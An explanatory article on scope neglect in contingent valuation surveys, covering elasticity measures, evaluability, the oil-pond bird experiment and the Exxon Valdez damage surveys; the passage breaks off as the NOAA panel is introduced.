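# Scope neglect: how people judge very large numbers of dollars and lives

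## What scope neglect is and how it is measured

In 1995 Jones-Lee and colleagues published a survey that asked people in Britain what they would pay for a programme to reduce the risk of non-fatal road injuries. When the programme prevented three times as many injuries, people offered only 29 per cent more. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) cites this result and several like it. Researchers call the pattern scope neglect, or scope insensitivity.

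Scope means the size of what people are judging, such as a number of birds, dollars or lives. People show scope neglect when their response changes little or not at all even though scope changes a great deal. The response may be a rating, a vote or a donation, but in much of the research it is willingness to pay, the most money a person says they would give up to obtain something. Safer roads and the survival of a species are not sold in shops, so economists use surveys to ask people how much they value them. This method is called contingent valuation. A scope test checks whether the stated values rise when the survey offers more of the same good.

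Scope elasticity is the percentage change in value for a one per cent change in scope. An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion to scope, and 0 means complete neglect. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an elasticity of 0.4, at which a 10 per cent improvement in the environment raises willingness to pay by 4 per cent.

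### How a response might grow with the number of victims

Suppose a person would give X to help one victim and R to help N victims. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) describes four possible curves for how R changes with N. The table adds a logarithmic curve and a flat one, and sets X at $10.

| Curve | Formula | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | R = XN | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
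| Flattening | R = XN^b, with b = 0.5 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Logarithmic | R = X(1 + ln N) | $10 | $56 | $102 |
| Flat | R = X | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Falling | R = XN^−b, with b = 0.5 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Rising faster than N past a threshold T | R = XN up to T, then XT(N/T)^b, with T = 1,000 and b = 2 | $10 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The proportional curve gives every victim equal weight. It also rests on the assumption that helping each additional person costs the same. This is roughly true of bowls of rice, but a village needs only one well whether fifty or a hundred people drink from it. Someone who values all lives equally could therefore have good practical reasons to give less than proportionally.

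On the flattening curve, each further victim adds less than the one before. The second victim adds about $4 and the ten-thousandth about five cents. Psychologists who think concern for lives follows this shape call it psychophysical numbing, by analogy with brightness and loudness, where the same physical increase is harder to notice when the stimulus is already strong. The logarithmic curve is even flatter at the top. Every tenfold increase in victims adds the same $23, so going from 100 victims to 10,000 less than doubles the response. Diminishing returns of this sort are common but not universal. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) found cases in which an extra unit mattered more at the high end of a scale than at the low end.

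The falling curve is stranger because the total drops as well as the amount per victim. On this curve, ten thousand people together receive ten cents. The psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the curve in 2007 to describe how feelings towards people in need collapse as their number grows. Dickert and colleagues extend it to aid, arguing that willingness to help often depends on feeling.

The last curve is for losses large enough to threaten a whole group's survival, when each further life might reasonably count for more. Dickert and colleagues write it as XN^b above the threshold. Taken literally, that makes the response jump from $10,000 at the thousandth victim to about $10 million at the next. The formula in the table removes the jump by joining the two pieces.

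They also call several of these curves exponential, but the curves are power functions, in which N is the base and the exponent b is fixed. In an exponential function, N would be in the exponent. For example, an exponential response that started at $10 for one victim and doubled with each additional victim would pass $10 billion at the thirty-first.

### Elasticity between two points

Given two sizes N1 and N2 and the responses R1 and R2, the elasticity between them is

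ln(R2/R1) / ln(N2/N1).

The elasticity of a power function is its exponent, whichever two points one picks. It is 1 for the proportional curve, 0.5 for the flattening one and −0.5 for the falling one. The elasticity of the logarithmic curve falls from 0.37 between 1 and 100 victims to 0.13 between 100 and 10,000.

Kahneman and colleagues take a survey on drinking water from Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, two leading defenders of contingent valuation. People could pay to reduce a risk from chlorination that ranged from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600. Across that range, mean willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of about 4. The elasticity is therefore ln(4.03)/ln(607.5), or 1.39/6.41, which is 0.22. For the British road survey it is ln(1.29)/ln(3), or 0.23. People in the two surveys were almost equally insensitive to scope, even though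 offers quadrupled in the first and rose by less than a third in the second.

Not all published elasticities use this formula. Dugstad and colleagues use a midpoint version, which divides each change by the average of its two values. For the road survey the choice hardly matters (0.25 against 0.23). For the water survey the midpoint version gives 0.60, nearly three times the result from the formula above, because a change can never exceed 200 per cent of the average of its end points. A 600-fold increase in risk therefore counts as only about twice as big as a tripling. Comparing elasticities across studies with very different ranges requires checking which formula each study used.

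Economists don't agree on how low a scope elasticity can be before it is implausible. Burrows and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.2 in 2017. Dugstad and colleagues reject that threshold as arbitrary, and report values between 0.13 and 0.58 from their own survey on renewable energy in Norway, which they consider plausible. Standard theory allows such low values. If a person gives up less and less of other things for each further unit of a good, as textbook consumers do, the elasticity must lie between 0 and 1, and it can be arbitrarily close to 0 without any irrationality. One common form of this defence is that people run short of money as the good grows. Kahneman and colleagues are not persuaded by it because the sums in these surveys are too small to strain a household's budget, which seems right for offers of $4 or $15.

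High elasticities also need checking. In a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between packages that differ in price and quality, researchers often fit an equation in which value rises in a straight line with quantity. That equation can only produce an elasticity of exactly 1. Dugstad and colleagues found this in several well-known environmental studies.

### One size each, or all the sizes

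Researchers can measure scope neglect with a between-person test, in which each person values one quantity and the averages of separate groups are compared, or a within-person test, in which each person values several quantities. Economists call these external and internal tests. Answers tend to vary least with quantity in between-person tests. In the best-known one, separate groups offered about the same amount to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds.

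Kahneman and colleagues give two reasons why within-person tests produce more sensitivity. Seeing the number change draws attention to it, and people can judge whether each number is high or low by comparing it with the others. But even people who respond to scope under these conditions may add its effect to their other feelings when they would be expected to multiply. Kahneman and Ritov told groups of people that an animal population in a coastal preserve had declined by a certain percentage, and asked how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to restoring it. Both the appeal of the species and the size of the decline affected the answers, but the effects were additive, so a steeper decline raised the amount by about the same number of dollars for a much-loved species as for an unloved one. If people were multiplying a value per animal by a number of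 animals, the increase should have been larger for the loved species.

Between-person tests have their own weakness, which is that separate groups may judge by different standards. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The first group gave higher ratings. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced this result to the scale. More than half of those who saw 9 answered "9", and on a slider without numbers 221 was rated larger. But with the same slider, people who saw −2 rated it larger than other people rated 2. Presumably nobody believes −2 is larger than 2, and the two groups were using different standards. The same could happen with birds or lives, so equal offers from separate groups do not prove that any one person values the two sizes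 equally.

Within-person tests may overstate how sensitive people are to scope. People like to be consistent, as Dickert and colleagues point out, so someone who has just put a price on a small number may give a higher price for a larger one mainly to avoid looking foolish.

### Evaluability, or how one knows that a number is large

A closely related distinction is between separate evaluation, in which people judge one option alone, and joint evaluation, in which they judge two or more side by side. One person can also see several options in sequence and half remember the earlier ones, so this distinction does not quite match the one between kinds of test. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, treat the two modes as ends of a continuum.

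In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee showed that people can value the smaller of two goods more when they see only one of them, but the larger more when they see both. Students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces, and the other heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the larger and $2.26 for the smaller, while those who saw both offered $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. The pattern was the same for dinnerware. Among people who saw only one set, the average offer was $32.69 for 24 intact pieces and $23.25 for a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. People who saw both sets offered more for the larger one.

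Hsee's explanation is evaluability, how easily a person can tell whether a given figure is large or small, good or bad. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream. Everyone can see whether a cup is overflowing. In separate evaluation the easy attribute therefore decides the price even when the hard one matters more, and a comparison makes the hard one easy. (Hsee expected that ice-cream sellers, who know what 8 ounces is worth, would not make the mistake, though he did not test any.)

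Hsee and colleagues use two business school applicants, with admission-test scores of 610 and 590, to show how the curve of ratings against scores depends on what judges know. Judges who each see one applicant and know only that higher is better cannot tell whether the score is good, so they give both applicants about the same neutral rating and the curve is close to flat. If they learn that the average is 600, the curve becomes a step, with 610 rated good and 590 bad. If the average is 500, both scores are good and get nearly the same rating. If judges learn the best and worst possible scores, the curve becomes a slope, which is steeper when the range is 550 to 650 than when it is 400 to 800.

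Most people who hear that a policy will protect 20,000 animals, or cost $40 billion, are like the judges who were given no average or range. They know that protecting more animals is better, but not whether 20,000 is a lot. We should therefore expect their responses to stay flat as the number changes, even if they care a good deal about animals. The drinking-water survey is a partial exception, because even a layman can see from the zeros in 0.004 per 1,000 that the risk is small.

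The effect extends to charities. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, described a charity that spends $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saves five lives with the rest, and another that spends less on administration but saves fewer than half as many lives. Some people saw one charity and others saw both. Dickert and colleagues sum up the finding by saying that people judge programmes by lives saved per dollar only if that figure is easy to evaluate. A high administration share looks bad even without a comparison, but people need a second charity's figure to judge whether five lives per $1,000 is good.

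These results have held up fairly well. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people and again found that people favoured the smaller option in separate evaluation in all three. The correction in joint evaluation was weaker, and for the dinnerware it was too small to distinguish from zero. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a 2025 replication, reports a similar result for an earlier experiment in which people set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and one with more experience. In separate evaluation, people favoured the programmer with better grades. Joint evaluation removed that advantage without reversing it. Comparing options therefore reduces the influence of the attribute that is easy to judge, but does not reliably make the more important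 attribute decide the outcome.

Joint evaluation is not always the better guide. Hsee points out that people eat their ice cream without a second cup beside it, so a separate judgement may predict their enjoyment better. This argument is much weaker when the judge is not the one who benefits. If a donor aims to help as many people as possible, the donor's own enjoyment doesn't matter, and comparing the options is more useful.

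### Perceiving a number, valuing by it, and whether one ought to

When people's valuations barely change as the number grows, they may have failed to take in the number, taken it in without adjusting their valuation, or considered it and seen no reason to adjust. Writers on scope neglect often don't distinguish these explanations.

Much of the evidence so far concerns the first possibility, if "take in" is understood broadly. The ice cream buyers could read "8 oz" but lacked a sense of how much it was. Values can hardly explain some other flat responses. Kahneman and colleagues describe experiments in which people sat through loud noise or unpleasant films and then judged the episode as a whole. Its length had little influence on their judgement, though surely everyone wants less of such things. Forecasts can also be insensitive to length of time. In 2012 the psychologist Barbara Mellers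 asked one group of forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months and another group how likely it was within six. The answers were 40 and 41 per cent, an unusually extreme case among her studies. A forecaster who ignores the deadline is answering from the general strength of the arguments, not expressing a preference about Syria.

People's values are harder to measure because their answers depend on how the question is asked. Dickert and colleagues showed 41 people in Vienna the proportional, flattening and falling curves as plans for distributing food aid in a village. The participants rated the proportional plan highest, and about three in four chose it. They were then asked to choose between a project that would feed 102 of 115 starving people and one that would feed 105 of 247. About two thirds of those who answered preferred to feed the 102. The study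 is very small, and the totals differ by only three people, so some participants may have treated them as equal and chosen by percentage. Still, it is an example of people understanding and endorsing a rule, then not following it a few minutes later.

A scope test cannot settle whether people should value more lives more highly, because that is a moral question. Dickert and colleagues treat the proportional curve as a standard because most people accept that lives have equal value. They also allow the threshold curve, because the survival of a group may matter in itself. Some philosophers deny that lives can be added up across people at all. Buyers of ice cream agree that more is better, so offering less money for more of it is a mistake by their own standards. Saying that a person is mistaken to give the same amount for a hundred lives as for ten thousand requires a premise about what lives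 are worth together, which the survey cannot provide.

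## Birds in oil ponds and lakes in Ontario: the first experiments

In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency held a workshop on how far it could trust contingent valuation. A 1981 presidential order required federal agencies to weigh the benefits of new rules against their costs, and a survey was often the only way to estimate the benefits of cleaner air or safer waste disposal in dollars. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who sat on the review panel, admired how closely survey answers sometimes matched market prices, but he wanted the agency to use the method only for things people use themselves. His evidence came from telephone surveys of Toronto residents he was running with the economist Jack Knetsch. His comments appeared in *Valuing Environmental Goods* (Cummings, Brookshire and Schulze, 1986).

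Kahneman and Knetsch asked three groups whether they would pay extra tax to clean up lakes and so preserve the fishing. One group was asked about the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of Ontario, another about the Haliburton region, and a third about every lake in the province. Nearly the same share of each group said they would pay at least $25, $50 or $100. The prospect of good fishing can't have been the main reason people were willing to pay, since Torontonians also offered substantial sums to clean up lakes in British Columbia, on the far side of the country.

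Kahneman used a shopping example to explain why this was odd. Suppose people want ten pounds of apples and a pair of shoes about equally. Their demand for both should be roughly the sum of the separate demands. It could equal the demand for apples alone only if having the apples made the shoes worthless. Clean water in Muskoka does not make clean water in Haliburton worthless, so he concluded that people were telling the interviewer how strongly they felt about fish in lakes, whichever lakes they were asked about. He called this symbolic demand, because a small flag stands for a country as well as a big one. He expected the same result for human lives but had not yet tested this.

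The surveys also gave him reason to doubt that people had any price in mind. The share of respondents who accepted a $50 tax rise for the Ontario lakes ranged from 18 to 64 per cent, depending on the figure the interviewer mentioned first.

The economist Richard Carson has criticised the lakes result more thoroughly than anyone. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997), he estimated average willingness to pay from Kahneman's own graph and got a figure about 50 per cent higher for all of Ontario than for Muskoka. Kahneman and Knetsch had described the difference as slight in 1992. They had not published a statistical test of it in either 1986 or 1992, although textbooks were citing the result as a fact.

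Both criticisms are fair, but an increase of 50 per cent is still small for such a change in scope. If Ontario had only ten times as many lakes as Muskoka, the elasticity would be 0.18, and with a hundred times as many it would be 0.09. There is also an adding-up problem. People offered about as much for Haliburton as for Muskoka, so the separate values for the two regions add up to about twice the Muskoka figure. Even on Carson's reading, people would pay less than that for the whole province. Diminishing returns could account for some of this, but the example of the apples and shoes applies here too.

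### Two thousand birds, or two hundred thousand

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Exxon faced claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see, and within weeks it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) reprints the monograph that came out of this work in 1992. One of the economists had read in a newspaper that more birds died in ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States than in the Alaskan spill. The ponds seemed a good subject for a scope test because they were simple to explain and less emotional than the spill. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test.

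In May and June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two malls in and around Atlanta, well away from the ponds. They excluded full-time students and anyone under 20, and 1,205 people filled in a bird questionnaire, which took 10 to 12 minutes. The shoppers read that waterfowl migrating along the Central Flyway, a route used by 8.5 million birds, landed in the ponds and died. They also read that new rules would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year to prevent the deaths. The questionnaire did not use the words "willing to pay" because the phrase had confused people in trials.

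Each shopper saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, which put the number of deaths at about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 a year. The questionnaire also described these numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the birds on the flyway, respectively.

The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The elasticity of the mean answer between 2,000 and 200,000 birds is ln(88/80)/ln(100), or 0.02.

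These means are calculated from 855 of the 1,205 questionnaires. Desvousges and colleagues discarded 206 answers that were not numbers. They also removed 95 zeros from people who objected to the question or the scheme (for example, because they thought the oil companies should pay), 18 offers that were above a quarter of household income or otherwise enormous, and 31 statistical outliers. Nearly all the outliers were offers of $1,000 or more. One shopper with a household income of around $30,000 had offered $5,000 a year to save 2,000 birds. Desvousges and colleagues also report results under other rules for extreme answers, and the last column of the table adds the elasticities.

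| Treatment of extreme answers | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds | Elasticity, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 outliers removed (main analysis) | $80 | $78 | $88 | 0.02 |
| Outliers kept | $162 | $127 | $134 | −0.04 |
| 5 per cent trimmed from each end | $79 | $92 | $90 | 0.03 |
| 10 per cent trimmed from each end | $47 | $63 | $62 | 0.06 |

The mean depends heavily on the rule, but the elasticity is close to zero under every rule. In the main analysis, two tests compared the full distributions of answers, and neither showed a significant difference between any pair of groups.

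The answers varied so much that the experiment could have missed a small effect. Based on the published standard deviations, the true difference between the 2,000-bird and 200,000-bird groups could plausibly lie anywhere from about −$21 to +$37. The top of that range corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.08. An elasticity of 0.2, similar to those in the water and road surveys, would have put the mean for 200,000 birds near $200, and answers proportional to the number of birds would have put it at $8,000. The experiment therefore ruled out anything more than a slight response.

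David Schkade and John Payne then gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. Carson reports the mean offers as $84, $62 and $122, and the medians as $25, $30 and $50. Schkade and Payne found no significant effect of scope. Carson reanalysed their data and did find one. He used the logarithm of each offer, so that a few huge offers counted for less, and tested only for an increase. The effect was still very weak. His equation implies that a hundredfold increase in birds roughly doubles the offer, an elasticity of 0.15.

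In a companion experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, shoppers offered a mean of $144 a year for centres that would clean up small oil spills, while other shoppers offered only $95 for centres that would clean up both small and large ones. This is poor evidence of scope neglect, because the questionnaire said the centres would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from small spills but only 75 per cent from large ones. Carson points out that people may have preferred the scheme that worked better.

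### Wilderness areas

The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues, also funded by Exxon, asked separate groups what they would pay to keep commercial logging out of wilderness areas in the western United States. The three areas were Selway-Bitterroot (1.3 million acres), the Bob Marshall (1 million acres) and Washakie (0.7 million acres). They found no significant difference in the value people placed on the areas.

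Diamond's team used a test that ignored the order of the sizes, which discards information. Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalyzed the data by fitting a straight line of value against acreage. Value rose significantly with size, and they could not reject a line through zero at about $42 per million acres, which would make value exactly proportional to area. But the largest area is less than twice the smallest, so this is weak evidence of proportionality. Diamond's team had also asked about all 57 wilderness areas together. Selway-Bitterroot holds about a tenth of their total acreage, so at $42 per million acres the whole set would be worth around $550. People offered $79 for it, against $29 for Selway-Bitterroot alone.

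That is an elasticity of 0.44, far from neglect and by far the highest in these early studies. In a related survey, Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard found that residents of four western states would pay only 28 per cent more for all 57 areas than for one. Popular accounts usually quote the 28 per cent and omit Diamond's figures, which nearly triple.

### Pricing an image

In 1999 Kahneman and colleagues proposed that people answer the bird question by putting a dollar value on a mental image. A shopper reads about the ponds and imagines one exhausted bird, black with oil, that cannot get out. The image upsets her, and she writes $25 to express how upset she is. The number of birds has little influence because nobody can picture 2,000 birds, let alone 200,000, and the bird she imagines is the same in every version. Kahneman and colleagues call this valuation by prototype, where a prototype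 is a typical member that represents the whole group.

The number can still have some effect. A shopper may notice that 200,000 is a lot and add something to the price of the picture, but she does not multiply that price by the number of birds. Kahneman and Ritov found the same additive pattern in their experiment with the coastal preserve.

If this account is right, the amount people offer should depend on how they feel about the animal. In all three groups of the bird survey, shoppers who agreed that any death of migratory waterfowl is a serious problem offered more than those who did not. People would also be expected to neglect scope when no money is involved, as they did with the unpleasant films.

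### Buying moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch had published a different explanation in 1992. They proposed that people pay to feel they have done their part. How much that takes depends on their income, their habits and how worthy the cause seems. Once they have paid enough to feel satisfied, saving more birds adds little to the feeling, so they have no reason to offer more. The economist James Andreoni had called such a feeling a "warm glow" in 1990 and used it to explain why people keep giving to causes the government already funds.

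Their main evidence came from another telephone survey. One group valued a broad package of environmental services, then said how much of that sum they would give to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and trained staff. A second group began with disaster preparedness, and a third heard only about the rescue equipment and staff. Carson reproduces the means, with medians in brackets:

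| | Began with environmental services (66 people) | Began with disaster preparedness (78) | Asked only about rescue equipment and staff (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 ($50) | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | – |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

People offered nearly nine times as much for rescue equipment and staff when they heard about nothing else as when they heard about these last. Each group offered between $123 and $152 for the first item it heard about, whatever that item was.

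Carson treats these as two separate results. He says economics predicts the fall along the bottom row, because someone who has just paid for one public good has less money left and less need of a similar one. The amounts are too small for money to be the main reason, so the argument depends on how far people see the goods as substitutes.

Testing for scope requires comparing the three groups' first answers. Carson objects that people who heard "environmental services" had little reason to think it included ambulances and rescue crews, in which case $136 and $152 are prices for different things. The comparison between disaster preparedness and rescue equipment is better, and there the larger good got the higher mean and twice the median. Each group had fewer than 80 people, and Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) report in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent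 Valuation* that the differences in means were not significant.

The bird data cannot separate moral satisfaction from valuation by prototype, because both predict the same $80 in every group. But if people are buying satisfaction, a second appeal should raise much less than the first, even when its picture is just as upsetting, because they have already done their part. Kahneman and Knetsch found a drop of this kind, though substitution between the goods would also produce it. The desire for a warm glow should also matter less when the payment is compulsory and anonymous. Carson notes that Andreoni's theory was never about paying taxes, and it is even harder to apply to the bird survey, where the money would have come from higher petrol prices. But Desvousges and colleagues heard people in trials talk about what they usually give to charity, so some of them seem to have treated a price rise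 as a donation. Moral satisfaction may well affect answers in some surveys, but it can't explain the judgements of films, which involved no payment.

Many economists did not see why this mattered. They argued that if a person would really pay $80, the programme is worth $80 to her, whether she wants to save birds or ease her conscience. Glenn Harrison wrote that he calls his own utility "jolly" and that what others call theirs is their business. This defence is reasonable for a single answer but fails when answers are added up. A hundred separate schemes that each save 2,000 birds would be worth $8,000 to the average household, while one scheme that saves the same 200,000 birds would be worth $88. A court that used the survey to set damages would have to charge a company far more for a hundred small spills than for one large spill that killed the same total number of birds.

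### Carson's reply

Carson accepted that surveys could produce answers that barely changed with the quantity at stake, but he denied that they had to, and blamed the way researchers had written and run them. He and Robert Mitchell had listed four faults in 1989. In part-whole bias, people value something larger or smaller than what the researcher has in mind, as when someone hears "Muskoka" and thinks of Ontario's lakes in general. In symbolic bias, which is similar, people treat a poorly described good as a token of some wider cause. Metric bias arises when the researcher measures in one unit and the public in another, such as numbers of birds and percentages. In probability-of-provision bias, people doubt that the programme will achieve what it promises, especially if it is ambitious. Carson thinks this last bias explains a survey in Kentucky in which people valued saving all the state's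 horse farms less than saving three quarters of them.

Symbolic bias is hard to distinguish from Kahneman's symbolic demand, but Kahneman and Carson disagreed about whether a better survey could remove it. Kahneman thought that many people have no dollar value for a distant lake, so no wording could elicit one. Carson thought a clear description, a believable plan and a patient interviewer would usually solve the problem. In one of his examples, a survey about toxic chemicals in sport fish showed no effect of scope in its pilot version, but a clear effect after the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand.

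Carson also disputed a claim by Diamond and Jerry Hausman that only the critics had run quantitative tests. He searched for surveys published since 1984 in which separate groups had valued different amounts of a good, and listed more than 30 that found a significant effect of scope. By his count, 19 of them concerned things that people value largely without using, such as old-growth forest, spotted owls and sea turtles, where Kahneman had first expected trouble. Several of the best had used long in-home interviews with maps and photographs. He thought failures to find an effect came mostly from small samples, poor design, and telephone or shopping-mall surveys that did not hold people's attention.

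Tests that asked each person to value several changes gave similar results. Michael Hanemann asked Californians to value three successive rises in the level of Mono Lake. They were not just offering more money for more water, since they valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers.

The list shows that people are not always insensitive to scope in such surveys, but it is weaker evidence that they are sensitive enough. Carson counted any effect that was significant at the 10 per cent level, however small, and his list includes Schkade and Payne's data, in which people offered about twice as much for a hundred times as many birds. How large an effect economic theory requires is a separate dispute. Heberlein and colleagues counted the studies in the same review differently. They found 22 that had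 investigated scope, of which four failed outright and two gave mixed results. They were not reassured, arguing that even the theory of gravity would be in doubt if it failed one time in five.

Almost everyone in this argument had a stake in it. Exxon paid for the bird study, Diamond's wilderness survey and the think-aloud experiment. According to Carson, several of the critics, including Kahneman, later testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies before a US government panel on such surveys. Carson himself had led the State of Alaska's survey of the spill. Desvousges and colleagues write that Exxon put no pressure on them, and one of them says the team chose its own questions, though Desvousges recalls that Exxon first sent round a list of topics it wanted studied. Another member of the team, Kevin Boyle, first worked for the government's lawyers and changed sides in a swap with an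 economist Exxon had hired. The funding is a good reason to examine the design closely, but it does not explain the three equal medians, and the team published enough detail for Carson to recalculate the results.

### Whether flat answers could be reasonable

The most common defence of the shoppers is that people have limited budgets, which explains only why offers don't get very high. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds cannot keep its offers proportional by paying $8,000 a year to save 200,000. But anyone who would pay $88 to save 200,000 birds could easily have offered less than a dollar for 2,000. Budgets would explain why the offers are so similar only if people reached the limit of what they can spend on waterfowl at 2,000 birds.

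Perhaps they do, if they think in terms of a fair share. Someone may think that a good cause deserves about $25 from each household and that others will make up the rest. This reasoning makes sense when a charity asks for money, but not when every household will pay. The United States had about 90 million households at the time. If all of them had paid the average offer, they would have spent about $3.6 million a year on each bird in the 2,000 version, and about $40,000 on each bird in the 200,000 version. Hardly anyone would endorse the first figure, which suggests that the shoppers had not worked it out.

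Some people may care about the survival of the bird population and not about individual deaths. The flyway had 8.5 million birds, and even 200,000 deaths would leave about 98 per cent of them alive, so these people could reasonably value the three versions equally. But they should then offer close to nothing, since no version threatened the population, and more than half the shoppers offered $25 or more. Desvousges and colleagues reply that if people really don't distinguish between losses of this size, then surveys are useless for most oil spills, which kill a small share of any species. That is a fair point about using surveys in court, but it doesn't show that the shoppers were mistaken.

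The wording of the percentages is a more serious problem. The number of birds rose a hundredfold, but a shopper who looked at the percentages saw "much less than 1", "less than 1" and "about 2". All three sound small, and the first two sound almost the same. This fits well with Carson's metric bias. We can't tell from the data whether people ignored the size of the problem or judged it by the percentages, because the number of birds and the percentages always rose together.

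Heberlein and colleagues add that people may like a part better than the whole, or know it better. They designed a survey in northern Wisconsin around this possibility. It compared, for example, 300 wolves with 800, in a region that had about 200, and a well-known chain of lakes with all 2,300 lakes in two counties. A resident who wants some wolves but not hundreds more can reasonably offer more for 300 than for 800. The same reasoning might apply to a Torontonian who loves Muskoka and has never seen the lakes of the far north, although the offers for British Columbia are evidence against this. It doesn't explain the bird results, since people who want to save 2,000 birds presumably don't object to saving the rest.

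The bird data also cannot exclude the possibility that people were guessing what the programmes would cost instead of saying what they were worth. Many people in the early discussion groups did this. Desvousges and colleagues added a sentence in bold type to discourage it, but they could not be sure that it worked. Netting over the ponds costs the same whether 2,000 birds land in them or 200,000. A shopper who wrote down her household's likely share of the bill would therefore have given the same answer in every version, even if she had read the number carefully and cared about every bird.

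## The Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon oil spills: testing surveys for scope

After an oil spill, a fishing fleet can calculate its losses by multiplying the missed catch by the market price, and a motel owner can compare the season's income with a normal year's. Most Americans who cared about the Exxon Valdez spill had no such losses. They had never seen Prince William Sound, the Alaskan inlet where the tanker ran aground, and had no plans to go. Economists call the value people put on such a place passive use value, or non-use value. It is hard to measure because it doesn't show in what people buy or where they travel. Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden estimated the recreation lost in the Sound at about $4 million, so a court that counted only visits would have charged Exxon very little for the dead wildlife.

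US law already recognised passive use. In 1986 the Department of the Interior let public trustees, the agencies that look after natural resources, claim damages for its loss under the toxic waste law. A federal appeals court upheld this in 1989, as long as the trustees could measure the loss reliably (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*). The court also rejected the department's ranking of methods, which had put contingent valuation last. After the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which meant the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, had to write rules for assessing damage from oil. Trustees needed a dollar figure to claim damages, and the only known way to get one for passive use was to ask people.

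### From household votes to a national total

The State of Alaska commissioned the survey described in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992). The researchers asked people how much they would pay to prevent another spill like the Exxon Valdez. In theory, they should have asked how much compensation people would accept for the damage, since the public owns Prince William Sound, but people find it implausible that anyone would buy their share of a wilderness. Asking what people would pay should give a lower figure than asking what they would accept.

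In 1991, interviewers completed 1,043 interviews in homes across the country. Each took about 40 minutes, nearly half of it spent describing the spill and a plan to prevent another. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. The team used cautious estimates of the harm and showed no photographs of oiled birds. Interviewers then asked how people would vote if the plan cost their household a single extra tax payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120, with the amount assigned at random. Support was 67 per cent at $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. Interviewers followed up by asking those who had said yes about a higher amount and everyone else about a lower one.

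The team estimated from these answers that the median household would pay $31. Multiplying that by roughly 90 million households gave a total of $2.8 billion. Each extra dollar in the household figure would add about $90 million to the estimated damages.

Multiplying the median by the number of households does not give the total they would all pay. Three households willing to pay nothing, $30 and $300 would pay $330 in total, but three times their median is only $90. The team chose the median because the mean depended heavily on which statistical curve they fitted to the votes. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) added two totals based on means. The lowest mean consistent with the answers was $53.60, or $4.87 billion for the country, and a fitted curve gave $7.19 billion. The largest total from the same 1,043 interviews is therefore more than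 two and a half times the median-based one, even without considering scope.

Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on the clean-up and restoration. People could disagree about how much of that spending counts as compensation.

Every respondent heard about the same spill, so the survey did not test for scope. The 2003 account offers indirect evidence, because interviewers asked people how much damage they expected without the plan. The published coefficients imply that people who expected a great deal more damage than the Exxon Valdez had caused would pay about 2.4 times as much as similar people who expected the same damage. This is suggestive, but these expectations were not randomly assigned, and people who care most about wildlife may also expect the most damage. About 30 people expected no damage at all, and even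 they would pay nearly half as much as those who expected the same damage as before.

### What the NOAA panel asked for

Exxon's economists told NOAA that answers to such surveys were not a measure of economic value. The agency's general counsel asked six social scientists to judge the matter, with the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow in the chair. (Solow and another member, the survey researcher Howard Schuman, had advised Alaska's team, though without responsibility for its decisions.)

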